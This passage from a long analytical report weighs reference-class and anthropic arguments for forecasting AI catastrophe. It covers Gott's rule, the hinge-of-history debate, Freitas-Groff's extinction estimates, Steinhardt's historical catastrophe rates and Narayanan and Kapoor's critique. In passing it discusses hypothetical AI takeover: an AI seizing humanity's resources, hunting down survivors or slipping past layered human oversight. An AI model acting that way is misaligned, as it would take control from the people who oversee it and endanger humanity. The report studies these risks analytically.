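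Gott's treatment of Bill Clinton's presidency suggests that other data, where available, can improve on his rule. Clinton had been president for 127 days, so the rule gave him between 3 and 4,953 more. The terms of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295 days, and adding the constitutional limit on terms and the chances of death or defeat narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796. He left after 2,795 more days. Gott says that estimates based on more data can be more accurate, and recommends his formula when no other data are available. He and Caves effectively agree that it is a last resort.

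Assuming that our time is typical ignores some of what forecasters know about AI. If S(t), the chance of going t years without a disaster, is proportional to 1/t, then the chance of a disaster in any one year is roughly 1/t. That is about 7% after 14 quiet years and half as much after 28, so the estimated risk falls with every quiet year. This may be sensible for a technology that stays the same. But AI keeps gaining new abilities and people keep trusting it with more important work, so the risk could just as well rise.

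Gott also says he would not use his formula at a wedding, because guests are there to see the marriage begin. Similarly, people are asking about AI disasters in 2026 because AI is changing quickly, so they may not be observing deep learning at a random point in its history.

### Are we at the most influential time?

The self-sampling assumption, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a more careful version of the idea that we are typical. Under it, one should reason as if one were a random member of some class of observers. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, illustrates it with a party. A guest who learns that the host secretly admires 4 of the 20 people present should give herself a 20% chance of being one of them, and a 5% chance of being the one the host admires most. In general, if m of n observers have some property, the chance that I have it is m/n. The anthropic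 shadow, or survival bias in the record of disasters, also depends on who is around to observe, but it concerns the past rather than the importance of our own time.

MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, uses the assumption against the view that people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live. By influence he means how much good one can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly instead of investing it. If humanity settles even a small part of the galaxy, there could be a trillion trillion people to come. The chance of being among the million most influential of them is then

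10⁶ / 10²⁴ = 10⁻¹⁸

or one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it is still one in a hundred million. To get from there to a probability of 10%, the evidence would have to multiply the odds by about ten million. MacAskill estimates that a randomised trial with a barely significant result multiplies them by about three, and the case for a decisive moment consists mostly of informal arguments.

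One objection is that we readily accept very improbable events, such as the particular order of a shuffled pack of cards. MacAskill replies that living at the most influential time is more like dealing the pack in perfect order, where the likelier explanation is that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, if we conclude that we live at such a time, he thinks it more likely that we have reasoned badly. As an example, he quotes Li Si, an adviser to the ruler of Qin in ancient China, who called his own time "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The example is awkward for his argument because Qin soon unified China and founded an imperial system that lasted about two thousand years.

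MacAskill also argues from the growth of knowledge. An educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves, accepted slavery as natural and knew of almost no way to protect the distant future, so his money would have done more good if he had passed it on to us. Knowledge is still growing, so people after us should be able to do more good with money than we can.

MacAskill takes two replies seriously. The first is that humanity still lives on a single planet, where one group or one disaster could reach everyone. The second is that the present rate of growth cannot last. At 2% a year for 10,000 years, the economy would reach 10¹⁹ times its present size for every atom in the galaxy. We are therefore living through an exceptional burst of invention, when we would expect to discover the technologies that matter most. He concludes that the most influential people may well live within the next few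 thousand years, but are probably not us.

Mogensen objects that this differs from the original claim. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who coined the phrase "hinge of history", thought our time was decisive because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity does survive, since it includes the trillions of people to come. Without that assumption, the calculation is very different. Let N be the number of people alive now or yet to be born, in millions. The chance of being among the million most influential is then the average of 1/N over the possible futures, not 1 divided by the average of N, so even a small chance that N is small can account for most of the result.

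Mogensen supposes a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. That possibility alone gives a person alive today a chance of 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about one in 77,000, of being among the million most influential people ever. This is some 13 trillion times MacAskill's figure. It is still small, but mainly because only a million of the 7.7 billion can be in the top million. On Mogensen's supposition, the chance that the top million are alive today is at least 10%.

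MacAskill could answer that he meant his argument to apply only if humanity has a long future. His tiny prior would then stand, but it wouldn't help us judge whether humanity will have a long future. The 10% in Mogensen's example has to come from something other than the assumption that our time is typical, such as an assessment of weapons, diseases or AI.

Mogensen finds a similar problem with MacAskill's claim that influence is rising. MacAskill supports it mostly by comparing us with earlier generations and finding that we have more influence. But the self-sampling assumption also makes it very unlikely in advance that we would be the most influential people so far. If the evidence can outweigh that improbability, MacAskill can't rule out in advance that it will also outweigh the improbability of our being the most influential people ever.

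This dispute matters less for early AI systems than it may seem to. MacAskill is mainly considering the theory that superintelligent AI will permanently set the values of the future, and his practical question is whether altruists should spend their money now or invest it. An early AI system could cause a fatal accident whether or not people today are unusually influential.

### Typicality as an argument for danger

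In *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, Alexey Turchin (2021) uses the same kind of reasoning to argue that danger is close. By dangerous AI he means any system that could cause a global catastrophe, even if only by helping people build weapons, so some early AI systems could qualify. He relies mostly on hardware, the performance of neural networks, surveys of experts and long-run growth curves, but one of his five arguments is based on typicality. It starts from the number of people in a position to think about AI timing, which he says doubles every five to ten years. Most members of a group that grows like this live near the end, so a random member should expect to be about a decade from the end of AI research, which he puts at around 2030.

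But someone in the field in 1995 could have used the same argument to expect the end by about 2005. Turchin could reply that most people who ever make the argument will be right, because most of them live near the end. That is true if the field keeps growing exponentially until it suddenly stops. If growth levels off, as it does in most fields, research can continue for centuries without a catastrophe, and most of the field's members will live long after the growth has ended.

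### The silent sky

*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that humanity as a whole is typical. If we are not unique in the universe, whatever happens here has probably happened in many other places. An AI that wiped out its makers and went on consuming resources would eventually have effects visible from far away, such as a star that suddenly dimmed. Our group of galaxies has over a trillion stars and has existed for almost 10 billion years, yet we see nothing of the kind. The post concludes that something usually stops growth before an AI gets that far.

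The post concedes that whatever stops civilisations from expanding could be self-destruction. A commenter made the more damaging objection that a civilisation that kept control of its AI would also want to expand, and we see no sign of those either. This absence is about equally likely whether AI tends to destroy its makers or to serve them, so it barely changes the odds between the two. It does count against a premise the argument needs, that the universe is full of civilisations like ours.

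Another commenter doubted that the sky is as empty of alien civilizations as it looks. Astronomers have individually catalogued only about 1% of the Milky Way's stars, and have checked tens of thousands for the waste heat that a vast structure around a star would give off.

The post is about superhuman AI that expands into space. If early AI systems had killed millions of people on a distant planet without destroying their civilisation, no telescope on Earth would have detected it.

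## What past inventions, species and catastrophes give as a number

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI catastrophe has no useful reference class, so they give no probability for it. Other forecasters agree that no class fits well, but have calculated the probabilities that several imperfect ones imply. Most of these are far below 50%, but many are still too high to dismiss.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff (2023) estimates the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) will wipe out humanity. AGI is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can, so his estimates are about later systems than the early ones this report covers. He knew of no earlier attempt to estimate this chance using reference classes, and he calls his own attempt rough and non-academic.

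His estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The table shows the risk over fifty years for four of his classes.

| Reference class | What he measured | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New intelligent species | Share of other species that died out because of them | 0 | 67% | 6.69% |
| Past threatening inventions | Chance that such an invention kills everyone, given that none has | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.94% |
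| Product defects | Share of products with a serious fault | 0.00000002% | 58.5% | 2.29% |
| Known extinction threats | Chance of extinction from asteroids, germ warfare and the like | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |

He also extrapolated from the harm that AI systems had already done, which gave 0.07%, but he considers that class uninformative about extinction.

The average risk across all the classes is about 4% as an ordinary weighted mean, or about 0.03% as a geometric mean. The geometric mean multiplies the estimates (in the form of odds) instead of adding them, so very small estimates pull it down much further. If three classes give 10%, 0.1% and 0.001%, the ordinary mean is 3.4% and the geometric mean is 0.1%. A forecaster who thinks one of the three is right, but has no idea which, should use the ordinary mean, because a one-in-three chance of a 10% risk is already a risk of over 3%. By that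 reasoning, 4% is the better summary, but its accuracy depends almost entirely on the classes with the highest figures.

### What humans did to other species

Superhuman AI would be more capable than anything already here, so the obvious precedent is the arrival of humans. Freitas-Groff starts with megafauna, large animals such as mammoths and giant sloths. About half of these species died out soon after humans reached them, between roughly 40,000 and 4,000 years ago.

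If humans were the only member of the class, the estimate would be 50%. But as far as he knows, no other clever animal, such as the chimpanzee or the gorilla, has ever wiped out another species. So he also divides the human figure by eight, the number of great ape species, which gives 6.25%, and by 450, the number of primate species, which gives 0.11%. The division by eight amounts to this:

chance of extinction = chance that the newcomer is like humans × share of species that humans wiped out = 1/8 × 50% = 6.25%

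The problem is the factor of 1/8, because the number of ape species alive today has no bearing on how dangerous superhuman AI would be. Someone who expects it to be as dangerous to us as we were to the mammoth would put the factor near 1, and someone who expects it to be no more dangerous than a gorilla would put it near 0. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that humans may be a special case, but adds that they are also the most intelligent case, which could make AI more dangerous than the average suggests.

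The class also includes mammals that people brought to islands, since they suddenly introduced abilities that were new there. Each new predator raised a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while new herbivores did not raise it.

Humans took thousands of years to kill off the megafauna, but the forecast covers only fifty, so Freitas-Groff considers two assumptions about how fast AI changes the world. If it does so at the pace of a biological species, the human precedent implies almost no extinctions in the first fifty years. If the pace depends on the amount of thinking done, measured in computations, AI could do as much thinking in that time as humans did in all of prehistory, and the full human figure applies. He gives weight to both, so the 6.69% depends partly on a forecast of computing power. Another table in the same study lists this mean as 8.24%,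 a small difference compared with the other uncertainties.

Megafauna extinction rates also suggest that the speed of arrival matters. In the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, 62% to 80% of the megafauna died out, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had long lived alongside humans and their ancestors. The climate was changing too, so humans may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a gradual arrival gives others time to adapt, although the animals in Africa and Eurasia had far more time to adapt than any regulator will have.

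### Asteroids, germs and faulty cars

AI also belongs to the class of things that people say could kill everyone. For some of these, such as asteroids and exploding stars, scientists can estimate the risk from physical evidence. Another reason to use this class, according to Freitas-Groff, is that extinction is hard to cause by any means, because almost everyone has to die at around the same time.

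His highest figure here is for bioterrorism, about 1 in 90,000 a year, or 0.056% over fifty years. No biological attack has killed close to 8 billion people, so the estimate extrapolates from smaller attacks using a power law, a fat-tailed distribution in which the chance of exceeding a given size falls as a fixed power of that size. The result depends heavily on the choice of distribution. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, a forum post, describes earlier work that fitted 111 types of distribution to deaths from war and terrorism and found "astronomically low" yearly chances of extinction.

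Freitas-Groff expects this class to understate the risk from superhuman AI. Unlike an asteroid, an AI with goals of its own might seek out survivors. But there is good evidence that a large enough asteroid could kill everyone, and no comparable evidence that AI could.

Product defects are a much looser comparison. Over fifty years, 58.5% of car models in the US were recalled, and about 8% were recalled over a risk of death. Regulators or makers withdrew 1.35% of new drugs for safety reasons. The lowest estimate is roughly the chance of dying from a serving of recalled meat. The estimates differ by a factor of nearly three billion because they measure different things, and none of them measures the risk of human extinction. Recalls also become more common as a society grows more careful, so a high rate may be a sign of safety. The 2.29% is therefore hard to interpret as a chance of extinction,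 and Freitas-Groff himself ranks this class among the least informative.

### Inventions that might have killed everyone

Past inventions are the class closest to the argument from past technologies. Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out each one for which he could describe how it might cause something like extinction, but none of them did.

The simplest estimate is the share of these inventions that killed everyone, which is zero. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites critics who say that the base rate of human extinction is zero, but calls this only mild comfort. The share would be zero after one harmless invention or after a thousand. Concluding from it that the next invention carries no risk is the same mistake as concluding that an airline with 100,000 safe flights can never crash.

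A better estimate allows for the shortness of the record. Let p be the unknown chance that a threatening invention kills everyone. Before looking at the record, the forecaster describes his uncertainty about p with a Beta distribution, a family of curves with two settings, a and b. These act like imaginary past cases, with a extinctions and b harmless inventions. After n real inventions, s of which caused extinction, the estimate becomes

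estimate = (a + s) / (a + b + n)

Freitas-Groff sets a and b to 0.5, a standard choice for someone who claims to know nothing about p. With no extinctions, s is 0, and the estimate is

0.5 / (1 + n) = 1 / (2 + 2n)

After ten harmless inventions, the estimate is 1/22, or 4.5%. Another common choice is to set a and b to 1, which treats every value of p as equally likely at the start. The estimate is then 1/(n + 2), or 8.3% after ten harmless inventions.

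| Harmless inventions (n) | Estimate with Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Estimate with a uniform prior | Highest risk per invention not ruled out at the 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 17% | 25% | 90% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 8.3% | 37% |
| 91 | 0.5% | 1.1% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The last column comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.01. If each of ten inventions had a 37% chance of killing everyone, all ten would still turn out harmless 1% of the time. So a record of ten harmless inventions is quite weak evidence of safety.

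The answer depends heavily on n, which depends on what counts as threatening. Freitas-Groff counted in three ways. Counting broad categories of threatening invention gave a risk of 4.5% within ten years, which implies about 10 categories. Counting each invention separately gave 0.5%, which implies about 91. For the third count, he worked out what share of today's emerging technologies come with a plausible claim of extinction risk, and assumed that the same share of past ones would have seemed threatening. That gave 5.9%, which implies between seven and eight inventions. A stricter count might include only nuclear weapons and engineered germs, which would give 17%.

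Some of this disagreement comes from counting in different units. If 10 categories contain 91 inventions, each has about nine on average. AI is presumably a category too, so it would bring several threatening inventions. With a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior and 91 harmless inventions so far, the chance that at least one of the next nine kills everyone is about 4.6%, almost the same as the 4.5% from counting categories. The low figure of 0.5% is the risk from a single step in AI's development, not from AI as a whole.

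With the uniform prior, the chance that the next m inventions are all harmless is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). This is nearly Gott's rule with inventions in place of years, so it too is a last resort.

Changing units doesn't settle what probability to start from. Both priors start with a 50% chance that a threatening invention will kill everyone, which few people would have believed of dynamite. A forecaster who starts at 1%, with a = 0.01 and b = 0.99, gets 0.09% after ten harmless inventions, about a fiftieth of Freitas-Groff's figure. With no catastrophes on record, the estimate is proportional to a, which the forecaster chose before seeing any evidence. Freitas-Groff concedes that the result depends heavily on the prior and thinks it should perhaps serve as an upper bound, because it leaves out other evidence, such as the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have survived. Survival bias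 may also make past inventions look safer than they were.

### Control without extinction

Freitas-Groff was surprised that his reference classes gave higher figures for AI taking control of resources than for extinction. His estimates of the share of humanity's resources that superhuman AI would control run from 5% to 60%, with means of about 16% to 26%. Humans use about half the world's habitable land, governments and companies hold much of the world's wealth, and a few inventions have transformed society. These things have happened, unlike extinction, so the estimates for control of resources depend less on the prior.

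Past inventions are also harder to interpret as harm. He puts the chance that a major invention transforms the world at 13.67% and treats this as another estimate of the share of resources, although a probability and a share are different quantities. Software could also run a large part of the economy while people still decided what it did. He acknowledges that control by AI could in theory increase human potential.

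### Catastrophes since 1500

A forecaster can count disasters instead of deciding which inventions were threatening. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and episodes of forced labour, and calculated the share of the world's population that each killed. Since 1500, 11 events have killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. Today, 1% of humanity is about 80 million people.

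For events that kill at least 10% of humanity, he puts the rate at about 0.2% a year, or once in five centuries. Events that kill more than 1% roughly follow a power law, with a disaster ten times as large being ten times as rare. Over the next 25 years, this gives a 0.002 × 25 = 5% chance that a single catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity. Five centuries should contain only about one event this large, so the estimate depends largely on the power law.

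The curve can't hold all the way to extinction. If it did, something would kill everyone about once in 5,000 years. A typical mammal species lasts around a million years, so the extinction rate for humans would be 200 times the normal rate for mammals. Killing the last tenth of humanity must therefore be much harder than killing the first tenth.

The record also has gaps. Historians know less about early disasters, which probably explains why catastrophes seem to become more common in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. Catastrophes have been much rarer since about 1960. Steinhardt thinks better farming has made famine permanently less likely, but suspects that the fall in deaths from war depended on American dominance, which may not last. If he is right about farming, a rate of 2% a year is too high for the coming decades, because famines were the largest group among the worst events.

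All 11 events were epidemics, wars or famines. Steinhardt also found far smaller death tolls from technological disasters. He concludes that a technology's newness alone is not a reason to expect a risk much above the base rate, since people have invented many things and none has killed 1% of humanity.

That conclusion depends on how one assigns blame. Ocean-going ships carried smallpox to the Americas, where it killed millions of people, and armies in the world wars depended on railways, artillery and aircraft. The list records these deaths under epidemics and wars, so it can show that no technology caused a catastrophe alone, but it can't show that technology made no difference.

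Steinhardt uses the causes of past catastrophes to decide which technologies should get a risk estimate above the base rate. A disaster can reach the whole world if it starts large, as a supervolcano does. Otherwise it has to spread, which he finds can happen by copying itself, like a germ, or by coordinating, like an army. Engineered germs copy themselves. Nuclear weapons resemble a natural disaster in scale and make the worst possible war worse. AI can be copied, adapts quickly to new data and can learn to coordinate, and it might also cause the political turmoil that has often come before wars and famines.

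According to his study of extinct species, most predators never wipe out their prey, because the prey evolve defences and the predators starve when food runs short. A predator is most dangerous when it is new to a place and eats many species, so that it can wipe out one and live on another. Humans met both conditions, and they could also plan hunts together and make tools.

This is a more useful way to use history than asking whether AI is a technology, because it gives reasons why one invention should be more dangerous than another. But finding a feature in past catastrophes is only half of what a forecaster needs. By Bayes' rule,

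chance of catastrophe given the feature = overall chance of catastrophe × (share of catastrophes with the feature / share of all cases with the feature)

The history of catastrophes helps count how many things that copy themselves or coordinate have done great harm. Working out what fraction that is also requires counting the ones that haven't, including most bacteria and football clubs. The early internet worms also copied themselves, and they came nowhere near killing 1% of humanity. So these features help identify where to look, but not how much to raise the estimate.

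Steinhardt expects AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5% chance that a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity in the next 25 years. The 10 points are his judgement, not a rate he found in the record, and they cover all AI in that period without separating early systems from superhuman ones.

### Who picks the class?

People who disagree about AI can each choose a reference class that supports what they already believed. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this long before anyone produced these figures. Yudkowsky held that no past situation was similar enough to give an outside view of when AI would arrive. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, answered that one could count how many predictions of supposedly unprecedented events had come true. Yudkowsky replied that if a class isn't obvious, "you can't make one up and call that an 'outside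 view'".

Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* compares three reference classes for AI that improves itself. One critic had grouped it with prophecies of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson grouped it with farming and industry, the great jumps in economic growth, and predicted that after the next jump the economy would double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would choose the origin of life and the point at which human design took over from evolution, where anyone expecting business as usual would have been badly wrong. He called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that AI obviously belonged to the class they chose.

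Yudkowsky does accept the outside view for predicting when students will finish their homework. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is when they said they usually finished. He compares predicting from such a record to drawing another ball from the same barrel. It works because the new case resembles the past cases as closely as they resemble each other. This condition is close to exchangeability, and mammoths and recalled cars are far from meeting it as precedents for AI.

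Yudkowsky objects most to using a reference class to end an argument and dismissing anyone who mentions the details of AI as making excuses. Hanson protested that he had never tried to do this and had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments. Hanson thinks the inside and outside views differ only in degree, and that a forecast should be judged by whether its concepts have a good record elsewhere. That is a fair test, and it applies to Yudkowsky too, since "recursive self-improvement" had no record when he wrote.

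In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that people used "outside view" for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, and even for a feeling that something sounded too weird. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved reference classes, yet all of them benefited from the good reputation of reference classes in forecasting research. He wanted people to drop the phrase and say which method they meant. One reviewer thought this went too far because the phrase still marks a useful difference, which another reader described as looking at patterns instead of mechanisms.

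Kokotajlo does not object to reference classes, but he distinguishes them from analogies, which have fewer cases and weaker similarities. By his standard, the effect of humans on the megafauna is an analogy, because there has been only one human species in that role. The megafauna estimate, which has the most influence on Freitas-Groff's average, therefore has the weakest claim to come from a reference class.

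Freitas-Groff discusses the objections that reference classes are used to end arguments and that they lead to "reference class tennis". On the first, he wants his figures to start the conversation and encourages readers to adjust them for other arguments. On the second, he answers that some classes are more plausible than others even when there are many, that the spread of estimates helps to show what range is reasonable, and that readers can at least see which class a very high or very low forecast depends on.

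The last of these answers is the most convincing. Only the megafauna give a risk of extinction close to or well above even odds, so someone who is nearly sure of doom must rely on that comparison or on an argument that doesn't use reference classes. Someone who puts the risk below 1 in 10,000 has to rely on something like asteroids. The case for concern does not depend on the megafauna alone, since the plain average of the four classes in the table is 3.2%, and 2.1% without the new species.

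Freitas-Groff's estimates run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a factor of more than 1,600, but this spread is less informative than he suggests because it depends on which classes he thought of and how he weighted them. Another forecaster could add ten kinds of harmless machine and pull the average down. Freitas-Groff more or less concedes this when he says that "the playing field for reference class tennis is large". His figures are good evidence against treating the risk as negligible on historical grounds, but they give little reason to prefer 4% to 1% or 10%.

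### From superhuman to early AI

The species comparison is of little use for predicting the harm early AI systems can do, because it concerns a newcomer more intelligent than everything around it. Leaving it out removes the highest figure from Freitas-Groff's average.

The formula for inventions works at any stage, but it gives an odd result for smaller disasters. No past technology has killed everyone, and by Steinhardt's count none has killed 1% of humanity either. With ten threatening inventions, the formula therefore gives 4.5% for both, although killing everyone must be less likely than killing 1%. When the record contains no such event, the estimate depends only on the prior and the number of inventions, not on how bad the disaster is.

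The record of past inventions is more useful for estimating the risk of harms that have already happened. Suppose that two of ten comparable inventions had each caused an accident that killed 1,000 people. The estimated chance that the next one would do so is 2.5/11, or 23%, with a Jeffreys prior and 3/12, or 25%, with a uniform prior, so the choice of prior hardly matters. Past inventions are therefore a better guide to whether early AI will cause a disaster the size of the *Sultana* than to whether it will kill millions, provided that they really are comparable.

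Product defects are a weak guide to extinction but a better one to the harm from early AI systems, because companies sell these systems to the public. About a third of new drugs had some safety problem after approval, but few were bad enough to withdraw. In Freitas-Groff's data on cars and drugs, nearly all the defects came to light within ten years. If AI products are similar, serious faults will be common and will mostly emerge within a decade, but each will do limited harm. The comparison covers accidents better than misuse, because someone might use an AI system, unlike a car, to design a germ.

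Early AI matters for larger disasters mainly if it makes epidemics, wars or famines more likely. Steinhardt puts the rate of events that kill 1% of humanity at 2% a year. If early AI raised that rate by a quarter, to 2.5%, the chance of such an event over five years would rise by about 2 percentage points. The one-quarter increase is an invented figure, and the record of past catastrophes gives no way to estimate the real one.

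## The case that no estimate from the past is reliable enough to act on

Freitas-Groff's figures cannot settle whether superhuman AI has a 1% or a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) go further and argue that governments should not act on any such figure. The essay is about extinction, which they think depends mainly on whether anyone builds superintelligent AI and loses control of it, so it mostly doesn't cover early AI systems.

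Narayanan and Kapoor object to forecasts of extinction as grounds for policy, though not as research or as advice to private companies. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes those people an explanation. If it restricts the open release of AI models, for example, it has to justify this to everyone who would have benefited from them. A probability estimate alone isn't enough justification, just as nobody would prepare for an alien landing only because two people had put its probability at 80%.

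### Past cases, theories and guesses

A forecaster can defend a probability with past cases, a theory, or personal judgement alone. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for extinction from AI.

Past cases are a better guide the more closely the new case resembles them. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data, which is good enough for setting premiums. Political events are harder to match to past cases. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, noted that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Extinction from AI is much further from any precedent. People have compared it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor say we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent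 AI or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for missing cases. No one has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. The harm from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

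Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows what happens when people do the calculation without such a theory. He discusses a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which humanity has four layers of protection. Extremely powerful AI may prove technically impossible, humanity may ban it, its goals may be harmless, or people may detect and disable dangerous systems. AI destroys humanity only if every layer fails. Someone with no idea how strong the layers are might give each a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed:

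chance of doom = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

Grossi then points out that some ways of overseeing AI rely on other AI with harmless goals, so they can't help if the third layer has failed. Allowing for this raises the chance that oversight fails to 75% and the chance of doom to 9.4%. He calls this an increase of roughly a third, but it is an increase of half. Some oversight may also depend on a ban, which raises the chance of doom to 10.4%. But there may be ways to survive that nobody has thought of. One extra layer for these would halve the original chance of doom to 3.1%, and four extra layers would cut it to 0.39%.

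These answers differ by a factor of 27, although the forecaster knows no more about AI in one case than in another. This resembles the reference class problem because the result depends on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities. Grossi concludes that one probably can't give a probability of doom, or even a range, without assuming something about the unknown ways to survive.

### The 2022 tournament

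That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor take their main evidence from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range geopolitical questions. Participants had to explain their forecasts and could earn money by persuading others. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 were far apart:

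| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. It suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed because nobody would prove them wrong any time soon. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI for the study described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

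The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament were also an unusual group. Readers discussing the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Readers also discussed a separate survey of the public, in which asking for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage lowered estimates by a factor of a million. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on tournament participants because they were more used to such questions.

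All this is good evidence that the individual numbers are unreliable, but weaker evidence that they are useless. The two medians differ only by a factor of eight, and the lower one is still alarming, because a 0.38% chance of losing 8 billion people is an expected loss of about 30 million lives. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that both groups may share a bias towards high estimates, since people who think AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out most reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think those who want to restrict freedom have to justify their numbers.

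### How many forecasts would expose an alarmist?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record, which forecasters might point to when they can't explain an estimate, is almost no evidence of how well they judge very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, and events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same, except that he gives 1% to anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event.

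One can compare them with the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and even there G loses very little on average. If ε is the lowest probability G will give, F's average advantage per forecast is of the order of ε², while luck makes the scores vary by far more. Ignoring constant factors, the number of forecasts needed to tell the two apart is

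N ≈ 1/ε⁴ = 1/0.01⁴ = 100 million

The Brier score, which uses the squared error of each forecast, needs about 1/ε⁶ forecasts, or a trillion when ε is 0.01. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates small risks.

But these numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, their scores differ only where the true probability is below 1%, and luck elsewhere cancels out. By a rough calculation, telling them apart with the logarithmic score would then take about 100,000 forecasts, or about 1,000 if all the questions are about events with a true probability below 1%. A simpler check is to look at 300 unrelated events to which G gives 1%. If his figures were right, the chance that none of them would happen is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so that result would be evidence that he exaggerates.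 Exaggeration on this scale is hard to detect in an ordinary tournament, but a tournament about rare events could detect it.

AI could make such a tournament cheaper. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writes that AI forecasters probably now match skilled people on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, and an automated forecaster can answer a thousand questions without getting bored. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that researchers don't yet know how well this skill carries over to less traditional questions. About a year earlier, AI did significantly worse when the institute tested it on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?").

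Human forecasters face the same difficulty, and a longer record doesn't remove it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of someone who has called many elections correctly and then predicts that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe the prediction, because skill at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting alien landings. A thousand good forecasts about floods and bank failures might likewise be little evidence of someone's judgement about AI. Anyone evaluating a forecaster has to decide which past questions resemble the new one, which is the reference class problem again.

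Narayanan and Kapoor also think scoring rules encourage high estimates. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to someone who assigns zero probability to an event that happens, so they say an unsure forecaster should report the upper end of a range. But the rule rewards reporting the ordinary average, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should report about 0.5%, which isn't an exaggeration.

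### Can history guide expectations without giving a number?

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor denied that history can support a probability, yet a year later they used it to predict how AI will spread. Their defence for doing both is in the essay, where they call AI's lack of a reference class "a matter of degree, not kind". Some events resemble their precedents more closely than others, and Narayanan and Kapoor say past breakthroughs and catastrophes can give qualitative insights into AI without justifying a number.

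A vague claim can hold even when the old case and the new one differ greatly. One can expect AI to change workplaces slowly, as electricity did, without knowing how many years it will take. Freitas-Groff's estimates, by contrast, change by orders of magnitude when he uses asteroids instead of mammoths as the comparison.

But a qualitative expectation is useful for planning only if it rules something out. Someone who expects small failures to give warning of larger ones must think it fairly unlikely that a large one will come first. If the resemblance to past technologies is too weak to support "less than 10%", it seems too weak to support "unlikely" as well. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor avoid precise figures, their predictions commit them to rough ones.

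Their answer is also compatible with numerical estimates where close precedents exist, as they do for many harms from early AI systems. A forecaster can reject every estimate of extinction risk and still use last year's fraud losses to predict next year's. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects are worth making.

### What inaction assumes

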